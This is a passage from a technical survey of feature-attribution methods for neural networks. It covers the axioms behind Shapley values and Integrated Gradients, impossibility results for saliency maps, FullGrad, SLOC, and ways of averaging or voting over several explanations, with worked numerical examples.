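3. A feature that never affects the output scores 0 (the "dummy" axiom).
4. Two features with identical effects on every mask get equal scores (symmetry).

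To see why, we can write the model as a sum of independent effects and interactions. In the running model f = x1 + 3·x1·x2·x3, linearity lets us score the two terms separately. The first term's scores are (1, 0, 0), because the dummy axiom gives x2 and x3 zero and additivity then gives x1 the full amount. The second term's scores are (1, 1, 1), because the three features are interchangeable, so their scores must be equal by symmetry and sum to 3 by additivity. Adding the two sets of scores gives the Shapley value, (2, 1, 1). The same steps work for any model, because we can always decompose its masked outputs this way.

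Gradient methods also use the model's behaviour between the baseline and the input, which allows more scoring rules. Path methods add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed in 2017 that only these methods satisfy additivity, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance (equal scores for networks that compute the same function). They also claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only symmetric path method.

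Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the first claim is false as stated. It relied on a theorem about sharing costs, where extra demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. Neither restriction applies to neural networks. For example, take f = x1·x2 with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1). A path can go around the unit square from (0,0) through (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1) back to (0,0), then through (1,0) to (1,1). Adding up the gradients along this path gives the scores (−1, 2). They sum to 1, the change in output from baseline to input, but x1 gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output anywhere on the square.

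Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such cases by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output, no score may be negative. The only methods that satisfy this axiom together with additivity, linearity and the dummy axiom are averages over monotone paths, on which no feature ever moves back towards its baseline value. The Shapley value averages over the monotone paths that switch features on one at a time, so these axioms alone do not distinguish it from Integrated Gradients.

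The second claim also needed correcting. Lerma and Lucas pointed out that symmetry only restricts features that have equal values and equal baselines, so a path may be straight in those cases and bend in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fix this by adding affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature changes units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among methods that use a single monotone path, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both conditions.

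With stronger axioms, they also prove that Integrated Gradients is unique among attribution methods in general, not only those that use a path. One version requires proportionality, meaning that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each score must be proportional to the feature's value. For min(x1 + x2, 1) at (2,1), Integrated Gradients gives (2/3, 1/3), which satisfies proportionality, while the Shapley value gives (1/2, 1/2), which does not. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more natural for dividing the return on a joint investment than for explaining a model. They doubt that any single attribution method is best, and suggest that the less common axioms show where Integrated Gradients is preferable.

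*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) still repeats the older claim that path methods are the only ones that satisfy additivity, linearity and the dummy axiom.

### One equation leaves the division open

A sum constraint is one equation. In a 224×224 image with one score per pixel, 50,175 of the 50,176 scores can still take any value. In the running model, the scores (2, 1, 1), (0, 0, 4) and (100, −50, −46) all sum to 4.

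Scores can also easily be made to add up after they are computed, by rescaling them. Multiplying the gradient (4, 3, 3) by 0.4 gives (1.6, 1.2, 1.2), which sums to 4 but ranks the features as before. *Soft Local Completeness* (Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, ICCV 2025) notes that even a map with the same score everywhere becomes additive after rescaling.

Building additivity into the method prevents this trick, but many different sets of scores are still possible. All path methods are additive, yet in the running model x1's score depends on the path. Switching on x1, x2 and x3 in that order gives scores of (1, 0, 3). Switching on x1 last gives (4, 0, 0), and the straight-line path of Integrated Gradients gives (2, 1, 1).

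Zhang and colleagues propose choosing the path whose scores have the highest variance, so that a few features receive most of the credit. For example, they prefer scores of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). If features switch on one at a time in the running example, this principle selects (4, 0, 0), which gives x2 and x3 no credit even though removing either lowers the output by 3. An exact search over paths is too slow for images, so their method, SAMP, moves the pixels with the largest predicted effect at each step. They report better deletion and insertion results than 12 other methods. A method does well on those tests by ranking influential pixels early, and SAMP builds its path the same way, so the results don't show that the sizes of its scores are right.

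A single feature gets the whole change in output as its score, but that score may still not show what the model does near the input. These three models all return 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 2.

| Model | Score under any additive rule | Slope at x = 2 | Output at x = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| min(2x, 3 − x) | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

For all three models, a score of 1 correctly measures the change in output from the baseline. But a user who takes it to mean that raising x will raise the output would be right about only one of them.

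### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this observation into a general theorem. They consider a user who wants to answer a yes-or-no question about the model near the input, such as whether raising feature j raises the output, and who sees only the saliency map. The user applies some test h, which may include a random choice. Two numbers measure how good the test is:

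Sens(h) = the lowest probability of answering "yes", over all models for which "yes" is correct

Spec(h) = the lowest probability of answering "no", over all models for which "no" is correct

Someone who ignores the map and says "yes" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. The theorem states that if the map comes from a method that is additive and linear in the model, then for every test

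Spec(h) ≤ 1 − Sens(h)

No way of reading the map can therefore guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem also requires the class of possible models to include certain piecewise-linear functions, which neural networks can easily represent. The question being asked about the model must concern a neighbourhood of the input outside which the model can still behave differently, including at the baseline.

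The proof constructs pairs of models that have the same map but different answers. For a model that is a sum of one-feature functions fⱼ, additivity and linearity together force each score to be

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ)

The score depends on the function's values at two points, not on its slope at either. A function can therefore have any slope near the input and still produce the desired score, as long as it bends elsewhere to reach the right value at the baseline. In the table, x/2 and min(2x, 3 − x) both have a score of 1, but only the first is rising at the input. If a test returns "rising" with probability p when the score is 1, its sensitivity is at most p because of the first model, and its specificity is at most 1 − p because of the second.

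According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the result applies to common tasks such as finding spurious features and algorithmic recourse (advising a rejected applicant on what to change). The plain gradient can succeed where Integrated Gradients and SHAP (the family of Shapley methods that includes KernelSHAP) may fail, provided the neighbourhood is small enough. For example, the gradient of min(x, 1) at x = 2 is zero, which is correct for small changes to x, but lowering x by more than 1 lowers the output.

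Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result, since a guarantee for the worst model might matter little if such models were rare. On average, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time, a lower bound that still allows a method to beat a coin toss. In their experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, Integrated Gradients and SHAP often performed close to random guessing, so the problem also affects functions that weren't built to cause it.

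### What the theorem leaves open

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy the theorem's two requirements. The theorem limits what a user can conclude from their scores about the model's behaviour near the input. Summaries often misstate this. Sarpong and Commey, for example, say the theorem proves that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. A user who only wants to know how much the output changed from the baseline can get the exact answer from an additive map.

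The theorem also gives no guarantee about methods that lack the two properties. *Prospector Heads* (2024) introduces an attribution method for large models that is deliberately neither additive nor linear because of this result. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, but that doesn't show that the method answers a particular question correctly, since a map of all zeros is not additive either.

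A later paper with a similar title, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" there describes a ranking, not a sum. The result relies on there being many equally good models that use the features differently, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues consider what can be learned about one model from one map. The proof also has a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

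Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then, where possible, querying the model directly. For example, to learn whether a higher income would help a loan applicant, one can run the model on copies of the application with higher incomes. They prove a guarantee for this approach and arrive at about 20,000 model evaluations. This is close to what a standard statistical bound gives, by which about 18,400 random inputs are enough to estimate the share of nearby inputs with some property to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, however many features there are.

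But a direct query covers only the question it was designed for, and random inputs can miss a rare exception. A saliency map is still useful to someone who does not yet know which features to ask about.

The other way to avoid the theorem is to restrict the class of models. In a linear model, dividing an additive, linear score by xⱼ − x′ⱼ gives the exact slope, so the theorem does not apply. For models that bend only slightly, the same division gives an approximate slope. If the slope of a one-feature model changes by at most L per unit of distance, the slope at the input differs from φ/(x − x′) by at most L·|x − x′|/2, so a closer baseline gives a tighter bound. For example, with a score of 1 at x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the slope must lie between 0.5 − L and 0.5 + L, so it is positive if L is below 0.5.

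### Weights, biases and FullGrad

An actual clash between two desirable properties appears in earlier work. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, consider piecewise-linear models, which include networks whose only nonlinear step sets negative values to zero. Near almost every input, such a model has the form

f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_D·x_D + b

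with fixed weights w and a fixed bias b. They ask for two properties:

- Weak dependence: the map is the same for all inputs in one linear region and depends only on that region's weights and bias.
- Completeness: one can recover the output, or its difference from the baseline output, from the maps and the inputs. The scores need not sum to it, so this is broader than being additive.

They prove no saliency map can have both in general. Weak dependence means the map must summarise D weights and one bias with only D scores, so different models share the same map. For example, the functions x + 1 and x + 3 both have a gradient of 1, and no formula can recover both outputs from that number and x. This counting argument also requires the scores to vary continuously with the weights and bias. Otherwise, a single score could store two numbers by alternating their digits, although no practical saliency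 method does this.

Both properties can still hold if the network has no biases, or if the baseline and the input lie in the same linear region, where the bias cancels out of the difference between their outputs.

The gradient has weak dependence but not completeness, while Integrated Gradients has the reverse. Srinivas and Fleuret demonstrate the consequences with a model that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both features are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0,0), Integrated Gradients gives these scores:

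| Input | Output | Integrated Gradients | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | (2.5, 3.5) | (3, 1) |
| (2, 2) | 8 | (4, 4) | (3, 1) |
| (4, 4) | 16 | (10, 6) | (3, 1) |

All three inputs lie in the same linear region, yet Integrated Gradients ranks x2 first at one of them and x1 first at another. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. Both columns are accurate, but they measure different things. At (1.5, 1.5), x2 contributed more to the rise from the baseline, but a small change in x1 would now affect the output more than the same change in x2.

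Their remedy is to give scores to the biases as well as the features. For networks with the piecewise-linear form above, the output splits exactly into two sums:

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

The second sum covers every bias in the network, including those hidden in operations such as batch normalisation. Together, these "full gradients" have both properties, and they need no baseline. For 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, they give 0 to x, 1 to the leading constant and 0 to the constant inside the brackets.

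This describes the arithmetic correctly, but it does little to help someone who wants to know which features mattered. The division also depends on how the network is built. The function max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) equals 1 for every x ≥ 1, but at x = 2 its full gradients assign that 1 to a bias in the hidden layer instead of to the output constant.

To draw a heatmap, FullGrad has to merge all these scores into one per pixel, so the impossibility applies again. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge this and call the heatmap approximate. It did well in both of their tests. Removing the pixels it scored lowest from ImageNet photographs changed a classifier's output less than removing those scored lowest by the other methods they tried. It also produced the largest loss of accuracy under ROAR on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

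Additivity cannot explain these results, because the heatmap Srinivas and Fleuret tested takes absolute values and rescales each layer. A version that kept the signs was much better at erasing the parts of a handwritten 8 that distinguish it from a 3, but did worse on the other two tests. They advise choosing how to post-process the scores according to the application.

### The sum as a soft local target

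Haddad and colleagues agree that a single sum is too weak to make a map faithful. Their method, SLOC, applies the same idea to many parts of the image at once. For each random mask m, the scores of the visible pixels should sum to the model's response to those pixels, r(m), which is the output on the masked image minus the output on a black one. The difference between the two is the "completeness gap":

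gap(m) = r(m) − Σ_{i visible} φᵢ

Suppose a classifier's response to "great grey owl" is 0.8 for a whole photograph and stays at 0.8 when masks hide the left side, the right side or a corner. If scores cannot be negative and the visible pixels' scores must add up to the response each time, all the hidden areas must score 0. Only the part that no mask hid can have a positive score, and that part contains the owl. A map that gives every pixel the same score could add up to 0.8 for the whole photograph, but it would then add up to less for the masked ones.

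When features interact, no map can close every gap, so SLOC minimises their squares. It divides each square by the number of visible pixels, averages over the masks and adds two penalties:

loss = (1/2M) · Σₘ gap(m)²/|m| + λ₁ · Σᵢ |φᵢ| + λ₂ · TV(φ)

Here M is the number of masks and |m| is the number of visible pixels in mask m. The first penalty favours maps with few nonzero scores. The second, total variation, favours smooth maps by penalising differences between the scores of neighbouring pixels. The program runs the model on all the masks, then adjusts the scores in 500 steps of gradient descent without using the model's gradients.

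Apart from its penalties, SLOC is another fitted linear model like LIME or KernelSHAP, with a weight of 1/|m| on each mask and a starting value fixed at zero. Unlike KernelSHAP, it does not have to match the output on the full input. In the running model, fitting all seven non-empty masks with these weights and no penalties gives scores of (1.25, 0.25, 0.25), which sum to 1.75, although the output changes by 4. The interaction appears on just one of the seven masks, so it has little effect on the fit. Haddad and colleagues state that SLOC does not guarantee an additive map.

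They compared it with other methods on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows some of the results for DenseNet201, a convolutional network, with all areas multiplied by 100. LTX trains a second network to find masks that preserve the prediction.

| Method | Additive by design | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOC | approximately | 60.5 | 9.1 | 51.4 |
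| LTX | no | 59.7 | 13.0 | 46.7 |
| Grad-CAM | no | 58.0 | 13.0 | 44.9 |
| RISE | no | 53.0 | 14.3 | 38.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | 44.1 | 11.2 | 32.9 |
| FullGrad heatmap | no | 37.6 | 15.3 | 22.4 |

Integrated Gradients, the only exactly additive method here, beat Grad-CAM on deletion but did far worse on insertion, so exact additivity did not predict which methods would do well. SLOC's lead was larger on ViT-S, a small transformer, where the difference between its insertion and deletion scores was 54.0, compared with 42.0 for the next best method. On photographs with several objects, the differences for ViT-S were 39.5 for SLOC and 27.3 for the next best method.

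SLOC may have an advantage in these tests because it fits its scores to the model's outputs on partly blacked-out images, and the tests also measure outputs on partly removed images. A variant called SLOCm raised the difference between insertion and deletion scores on DenseNet201 to 56.4, but it selects the map with the largest difference for each photograph, so that figure is not a fair comparison.

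FunnyBirds, a benchmark of artificial birds, avoids some of this overlap by removing whole body parts, such as a beak or a wing, and including birds with missing parts in the training data. SLOC also scored highest there, but by a smaller margin, with 0.78 against 0.73 for the next method on ResNet50 and 0.88 against 0.87 on ViT-B, a larger transformer. DIX, a path method that works on the network's internal layers, was better at outlining objects. Its overlap with hand-drawn outlines was 0.66, against 0.56 for SLOC. Haddad and colleagues reply that a model may need only part of an object to recognise it.

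SLOC and RISE both start from random masks, and the gap between them may come from SLOC fitting local sums where RISE averages outputs. But SLOC also tunes the share of visible patches for each image and penalises scattered scores, and the main comparison does not separate these effects. An advantage for local sums would agree with the earlier finding by Liu and colleagues that regression estimates Banzhaf values far more accurately than averaging does.

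## Does averaging several explanations make them more faithful?

Different saliency methods often give different maps of the same prediction. Instead of choosing one, a user can take a weighted average of the finished maps, where map k has a nonnegative weight wₖ and the weights sum to 1. If all the maps are additive for the same baseline, the combined map is additive too.

### When errors cancel

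Infidelity is a squared error, and squared errors have a useful property under averaging. Suppose a perturbation lowers the output by t, and map k predicts a drop of pₖ. Each prediction is a weighted sum of scores, so the combined map predicts p̄ = Σₖ wₖ·pₖ, the weighted average of the separate predictions. We can split each map's error into two parts:

pₖ − t = (pₖ − p̄) + (p̄ − t)

If we square both sides and average over the maps, the cross term disappears, because the deviations from p̄ average to zero. Rearranging gives

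(p̄ − t)² = Σₖ wₖ·(pₖ − t)² − Σₖ wₖ·(pₖ − p̄)²

Averaged over all perturbations, the infidelity of the combined map therefore equals the average infidelity of its parts minus the spread among their predictions. The table shows two cases with equal weights and an observed drop of 10.

| Predictions | Squared errors | Average error | Spread | Error of the combined map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 14 | 4 and 16 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
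| 12 and 14 | 4 and 16 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

In the first case, one map predicts too little and the other too much, so their errors partly cancel. In the second, both predict too much, and the combined map is worse than the better map alone. Because the spread is never negative, a combined map's error is never larger than the average error of its parts, but it can be larger than the error of the best one.

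Suppose two maps are averaged with equal weights. Let A and B be their infidelities, with A the smaller, and let C be the average product of their errors. The combined infidelity is (A + B + 2C)/4, which is below A only if B + 2C < 3A. If the errors are unrelated, C is zero, and adding the worse map helps as long as its infidelity is less than three times that of the better one. If the errors tend to be similar, C is positive, and the worse map's infidelity must be closer to the better one's for averaging to help.

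The running model f = x1 + 3·x1·x2·x3 shows both outcomes. Averaging the removal scores (4, 3, 3) with the inclusion scores (1, 0, 0) gives (2.5, 1.5, 1.5), with these infidelities:

| Features removed | (4, 3, 3) | (1, 0, 0) | Average (2.5, 1.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one at a time | 0 | 9 | 2.25 |
| two at a time | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| all three | 36 | 9 | 2.25 |

The average is more accurate than either map when two or three features are removed at once, but less accurate for single removals, which one of the maps predicts perfectly. Weighting the maps by 1/3 and 2/3 instead would give the Shapley values, (2, 1, 1), which exactly predict the effect of removing all three features.

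### Rankings have no such guarantee

The derivation above holds only when predictions are linear in the scores and the error is squared. Deletion and insertion tests instead use only the order of the features, and averaging two maps can rank a feature first that neither map ranked first.

Suppose a model computes f = x1·x2 and ignores a third feature, x3. At the input (1,1,1), with a baseline of zero, two maps give the scores (3, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 2). Each map ranks a relevant feature first, so the output drops to zero after one removal, and the deletion area is 0.25. Their average, (1.5, 1.5, 2), ranks the irrelevant x3 first, which doubles the area to 0.5. For single removals, however, averaging halves the infidelity from 3 to 1.5. Averaging can also worsen the insertion score. If the model is max(x1, x2) instead, each map has an insertion area of 0.75, but their average has an area of only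 0.5.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness have the same weakness when a user picks the important words by score, because they too depend only on which words rank highest.

### Putting the maps on one scale

Averaging also requires rescaling the maps to comparable units, because otherwise the map with the largest numbers dominates the result. Gradients are rates of change, RISE scores are average outputs, and some heatmaps are computed by multiplying internal values that can be arbitrarily large.

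The choice of rescaling method can change the ranking. For example, two maps might give features x1, x2 and x3 the scores (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 3). Dividing each map by its largest score and averaging gives (0.67, 0.75, 0.5), which ranks x2 first. Dividing each by its sum instead gives about (0.40, 0.38, 0.21), which ranks x1 first. Dividing by the sum gives less influence to maps that spread their scores over many features.

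Recent work has not settled on one way to scale the maps. *MESD* (2026), which measures how fairly explanations treat different groups of people, divides each map by the sum of its absolute scores and keeps the signs. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) scales each map to a norm of 1.

Rescaling an additive map to sum to 1 means its values are no longer in the units of the output, and no set of convex weights can restore those units.

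### Early experiments with plain averages

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, applied the error decomposition to whole maps. They assumed that a "true" explanation exists and showed that the average map is at least as close to it as the individual maps typically are. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the same algebra works for any target, including a wrong explanation or an unrelated picture.

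Their experiments provide better evidence. They scaled each map to sum to one, kept only positive scores, and averaged five gradient methods. A second version divided each averaged score by the standard deviation among the maps plus a constant, so that features on which the methods disagreed scored lower. They then removed segments from ImageNet photographs in order of importance and scored each map by how early the output fell, with higher scores being better.

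| Network | Best single map | Plain average | Average divided by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 78.7 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet101 | 77.8 | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet50 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG19 | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | 75.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 |

The plain average won on four networks and tied with Guided Backprop on ResNet50. The best single method varied between networks, so a user who did not know which to choose would have gained more from averaging than the table shows. Rieger and Hansen also reported that averages were much harder to manipulate. An attacker can alter an image imperceptibly to change its saliency map, but an alteration designed for one method often has little effect on another.

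In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020), Bhatt, Weller and Moura proved similar bounds for two other quantities. An average map is at most as far from an assumed optimal map as its parts are on average, and its sensitivity to small changes in the input is at most the weighted average of theirs. They conclude from the second bound that a convex combination is no more sensitive than its least sensitive part, but this does not follow, because a weighted average can exceed the smallest value.

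Bhatt and colleagues also show that averaging can make an explanation harder to read. The maps (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each assign all importance to one feature, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), divides it equally between two. Their measure of complexity, the entropy of the absolute scores, rises from its minimum of 0 to the maximum for two features. To avoid this, they search between the individual maps and their average for a map that is no more complex than any of the originals.

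In *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, Mahlau and Nolde (2022) combined seven saliency maps of a ResNet18 classifier in ten ways and tested each combination on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 images of German traffic signs. On ImageNet, the plain average had a better insertion score than any single map. Three single maps had better deletion scores than the average, but much worse insertion scores.

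Most of the complex rules did no better than the plain average. The best one subtracted half the maps' standard deviation from their mean. It raised the insertion area from 0.381 to 0.390 on ImageNet and from 0.674 to 0.680 on the traffic signs, and changed the deletion area by at most 0.001.

When Mahlau and Nolde added maps to the average one at a time, from best to worst, the fourth, fifth and seventh lowered the insertion score. For deletion, the best ensemble contained only two maps. They still recommend including every available map, because the loss was small and finding the best subset takes a lot of work.

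They also compared four ways of rescaling the maps. Scaling each map to run from 0 to 1 was best for insertion, and dividing by a norm was best for deletion. Subtracting each map's mean and dividing by its standard deviation was close to the best on both.

### Choosing the weights for each prediction

A plain average gives a poor map as much influence as a good one. Decker and colleagues instead choose new weights for every prediction. To optimise for faithfulness, their method works as follows:

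1. Compute several saliency maps, take absolute values, and divide each map by its largest score.
2. Choose 50 random image areas, each covering 20% of the image. Replace each area with a blurred copy and record the change in output.
3. For each area, calculate the change that each map predicts.
4. Find the convex weights that give the combined prediction the smallest mean squared error.

The last step is easy to solve. If eₖ is the error of map k, the combined error is Σₖ wₖ·eₖ, and its mean square is

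Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼ·wₖ·E[eⱼ·eₖ]

This is a quadratic function of the weights that never curves downwards, so standard software can find its global minimum. If the predictions for a drop of 10 are 8 and 14, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give exactly 10. If they are 12 and 14, the best choice is to put all the weight on 12. Because all the weight can go on one map, optimised weights can match the best single map, while a plain average may not.

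The same method works for other quality measures based on squared distances. A second version minimises sensitivity, the average squared change in the map when small random noise alters the input. A third minimises the sum of both measures.

Fifty areas are only a sample, so the weights may not be the best ones for all possible areas. A theorem by Decker and colleagues bounds the excess error. With k maps and m samples, it is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

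C · √(4·ln(16k/δ)/m)

Quadrupling the number of samples halves the bound, and adding maps raises it only slightly. But the proof sets C to at least five times the largest squared error that any map can make. With seven maps, 50 samples and 95% confidence, the bound is at least 3.9 times that largest squared error. Infidelity can never exceed the largest squared error, so the theorem guarantees nothing at the sample size used in the experiments. More than 771 samples would be needed to bring the bound below that error.

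The measurements are more persuasive. Decker and colleagues tested the weights on 200 new areas per image. The table shows the resulting infidelities on ImageNet (lower is better).

| Classifier | Best single map | Plain average | Weights tuned for robustness | Weights tuned for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.678 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.956 | 2.595 |
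| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.483 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.407 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.366 | 0.335 |

Weights tuned for faithfulness lowered infidelity by 7% to 13% compared with the best single map. The plain average was worse than the best single map on all five classifiers, and again on four further datasets, one of everyday objects and three of medical images. Plain averaging did worse here than in Rieger and Hansen's ranking test, even though averaging has a guarantee for infidelity and none for the ranking test. The guarantee compares the average only with a typical map among those averaged, and several of the seven maps were poor.

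Robustness improved more. On ResNet18, the most stable single map had a sensitivity of 0.483. Averaging with weights tuned to reduce sensitivity lowered this to 0.410, while the plain average scored 0.529. The tuned weights gave the most robust explanations on all five classifiers in that experiment, both on average and in the worst case.

Much of the benefit came from the first few maps. In a smaller test on ResNet18, infidelity was 2.69 with two maps, 2.46 with three and 2.43 with five or more. Mixing gradient and masking methods gave an infidelity of 2.76, compared with 2.82 for gradient methods alone and 2.92 for masking methods alone.

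Depending on the image, the best weight for most methods ranged from almost none to almost all of the total. Part of the gain may therefore have come from picking a good map for each image rather than from combining maps. A fair control would use the same 50 areas to select one map per image, but the published comparison does not include one.

### Is the improvement more than tuning to the test?

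Weights chosen to minimise infidelity will naturally have low infidelity. Decker and colleagues respond to this objection by evaluating the weights on new perturbations and with other metrics. The test on new perturbations rules out that the weights merely fit 50 particular areas. But the new areas come from the same distribution as the old ones, so the test does not show that infidelity under blurring is the right target.

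Tests with replacements other than the one used for tuning are somewhat stronger evidence. On ResNet18, weights tuned with blurring also gave the lowest or nearly the lowest infidelity when pixels were replaced with zeros or with the image's mean. With zeros, infidelity was 2.82, compared with 3.14 for the best single map.

ROAD, which removes the top-scored pixels and fills them in from their neighbours, is a more independent test because it uses only the ranking of the pixels. The table shows the average change in the ResNet18 classifier's confidence, and a larger fall is better.

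| Map | Change in confidence |
|---|---|
| Weights tuned for robustness | −10.37 |
| Weights tuned for both | −10.25 |
| VarGrad | −9.84 |
| Guided Backprop | −9.77 |
| Plain average | −9.57 |
| Weights tuned for faithfulness | −9.50 |

The weights tuned for infidelity did worse than the plain average and two of the single maps. They beat the plain average only while at most 40% of the pixels were missing. The best result came from weights chosen only to make the map stable, without using the model's response to perturbations. The objection is therefore partly right, since tuning for one faithfulness measure improved results on closely related measures but not reliably on a different kind of test.

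The rescaling in the first step also prevents these maps from showing that a feature lowers the output. It takes absolute values, which makes every score non-negative, and averaging with convex weights keeps the scores non-negative. For f = 2·x1 − x2 at (1,1), removing x2 raises the output by 1, but every average of these maps predicts that the output will fall or stay the same.

Finding the weights took about one second per image for faithfulness and 8 to 37 seconds for robustness, because the robustness calculation recomputes every map on noisy inputs. Decker and colleagues consider these times acceptable for critical decisions. They also warn that combining maps cannot correct a weakness that all the methods share.

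### Voting on the order of features

If only the ranking matters, combining ranks may make more sense than combining scores. Xu, Anguita and colleagues compared simple averaging with four voting rules in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (2026). Borda count gives each image patch points for its place in each ranking and adds them up. The Kemeny–Young rule selects the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the individual rankings. Reciprocal rank fusion gives extra weight to top places, and the Schulze method ranks patches by comparing them in pairs.

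Voting can also fail to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. In the example of the maps (3, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 2), Borda count ties the two relevant features with the irrelevant one.

The theory behind these rules assumes that each ranking is a noisy copy of one correct ranking and that larger errors are exponentially rarer. Xu and colleagues therefore tested each rule twice, once on all ten saliency maps and once on a smaller set whose disagreements matched that assumption. They masked the 20 patches ranked most important and measured classification performance, so lower scores are better.

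| Rule | ImageNet, all maps | ImageNet, filtered | Skin images, all maps | Skin images, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.37 | – | 0.57 | – |
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Schulze | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The best single map scored 0.34 on ImageNet and 0.52 on the skin images. When the ensembles used all ten maps, none beat it on ImageNet and only two beat it on the skin images. After filtering, all four voting rules beat the best single map.

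Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to satisfying the theory's assumption, but it might come from filtering out poor maps, whatever the voting rule, because they did not include a filtered version of the simple average. The filtered ensembles also lost their advantage over the best single map on a second ImageNet measure, based on whether the predicted class changed. They scored between 0.37 and 0.43, while the best single map scored 0.34, and lower is again better.

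### Training a network on the best maps

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses several maps as training data instead of averaging them. For each input, it discards near-duplicates and keeps only maps that pass a threshold on all ten of the paper's faithfulness metrics. It then trains a neural network to produce similar maps. As training proceeds, the goal shifts from imitating these maps to producing scores that correlate with the effects of removing features.

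The tests of DeepFaith covered 12 combinations of model and dataset, including images, text and tables. Its average rank over the ten metrics was the best in ten combinations and tied for the best in the other two. On one model, it took 3 milliseconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with 95 for Integrated Gradients, not counting training time. Training with both goals worked better than training with either alone. On the same model, the deletion area, where lower is better, was 0.127 with both, 0.185 with imitation alone and 0.380 with correlation alone.

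The circularity is more serious here than in the work of Decker and colleagues, because the same ten metrics select the training maps and evaluate the result. Some baselines were also weak, since LIME and KernelSHAP used only ten samples each. The comparison did not include a plain average of the selected maps, so it cannot show whether the trained network improves on averaging.

To support their approach, Guo and colleagues prove that one map can be optimal on all ten metrics. The proof assumes that a single map maximizes the correlation for every collection of removals, but the running model has no such map. Removing nothing, x2 alone, or x1 alone lowers the output by 0, 3, or 4 respectively, so a perfect correlation needs scores for x2 and x1 in the ratio 3 to 4. Removing nothing, x1 alone, or both lowers it by 0, 4, or 4 respectively, so a perfect correlation needs a score of zero for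 x2. This agrees with the finding by Shanklin and colleagues that opposite maps can score best under different faithfulness criteria even when every measurement is exact.

### Averaging over retrained models

The averages so far combined maps of a single trained model. Another kind of ensemble averages explanations from several training runs of the model. This is meant to make the explanations more stable, because retraining with another random seed can change which features the model relies on, especially when the features are collinear, meaning they carry overlapping information. For example, a lender's model might rely mainly on income after one training run and mainly on the debt-to-income ratio after the next.

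*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no ranking of such features can have three properties at once:

- Faithful: if one feature matters more than another to a model, it ranks higher for that model.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained version.
- Complete: for every pair of features, one ranks above the other.

The proof takes two versions of the model, one that relies more on income and one that relies more on debt. A complete ranking must place one of these features above the other, and stability requires the same order for both versions. Whichever order the ranking uses, it is unfaithful to one of the versions. The paper applies this argument to a feature's importance over a whole dataset, but it also holds for scores that explain a single prediction.

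Its remedy, DASH, averages Shapley-based importances over many retrained models. This gives up completeness, meaning a ranking of every feature against every other, because features that are interchangeable in the data should end up tied. Five such features could be ranked in 120 different orders, but the order lost by tying them would have been random anyway.

On simulated data with correlated features, two single models disagreed on the order of a pair 16% to 19% of the time. Averages over 25 models disagreed 3% to 4% of the time, which is a large improvement but not the "below 1%" in the paper's summary. The number of models needed for an error rate of 5% is about

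M = 2.71·σ²/Δ²

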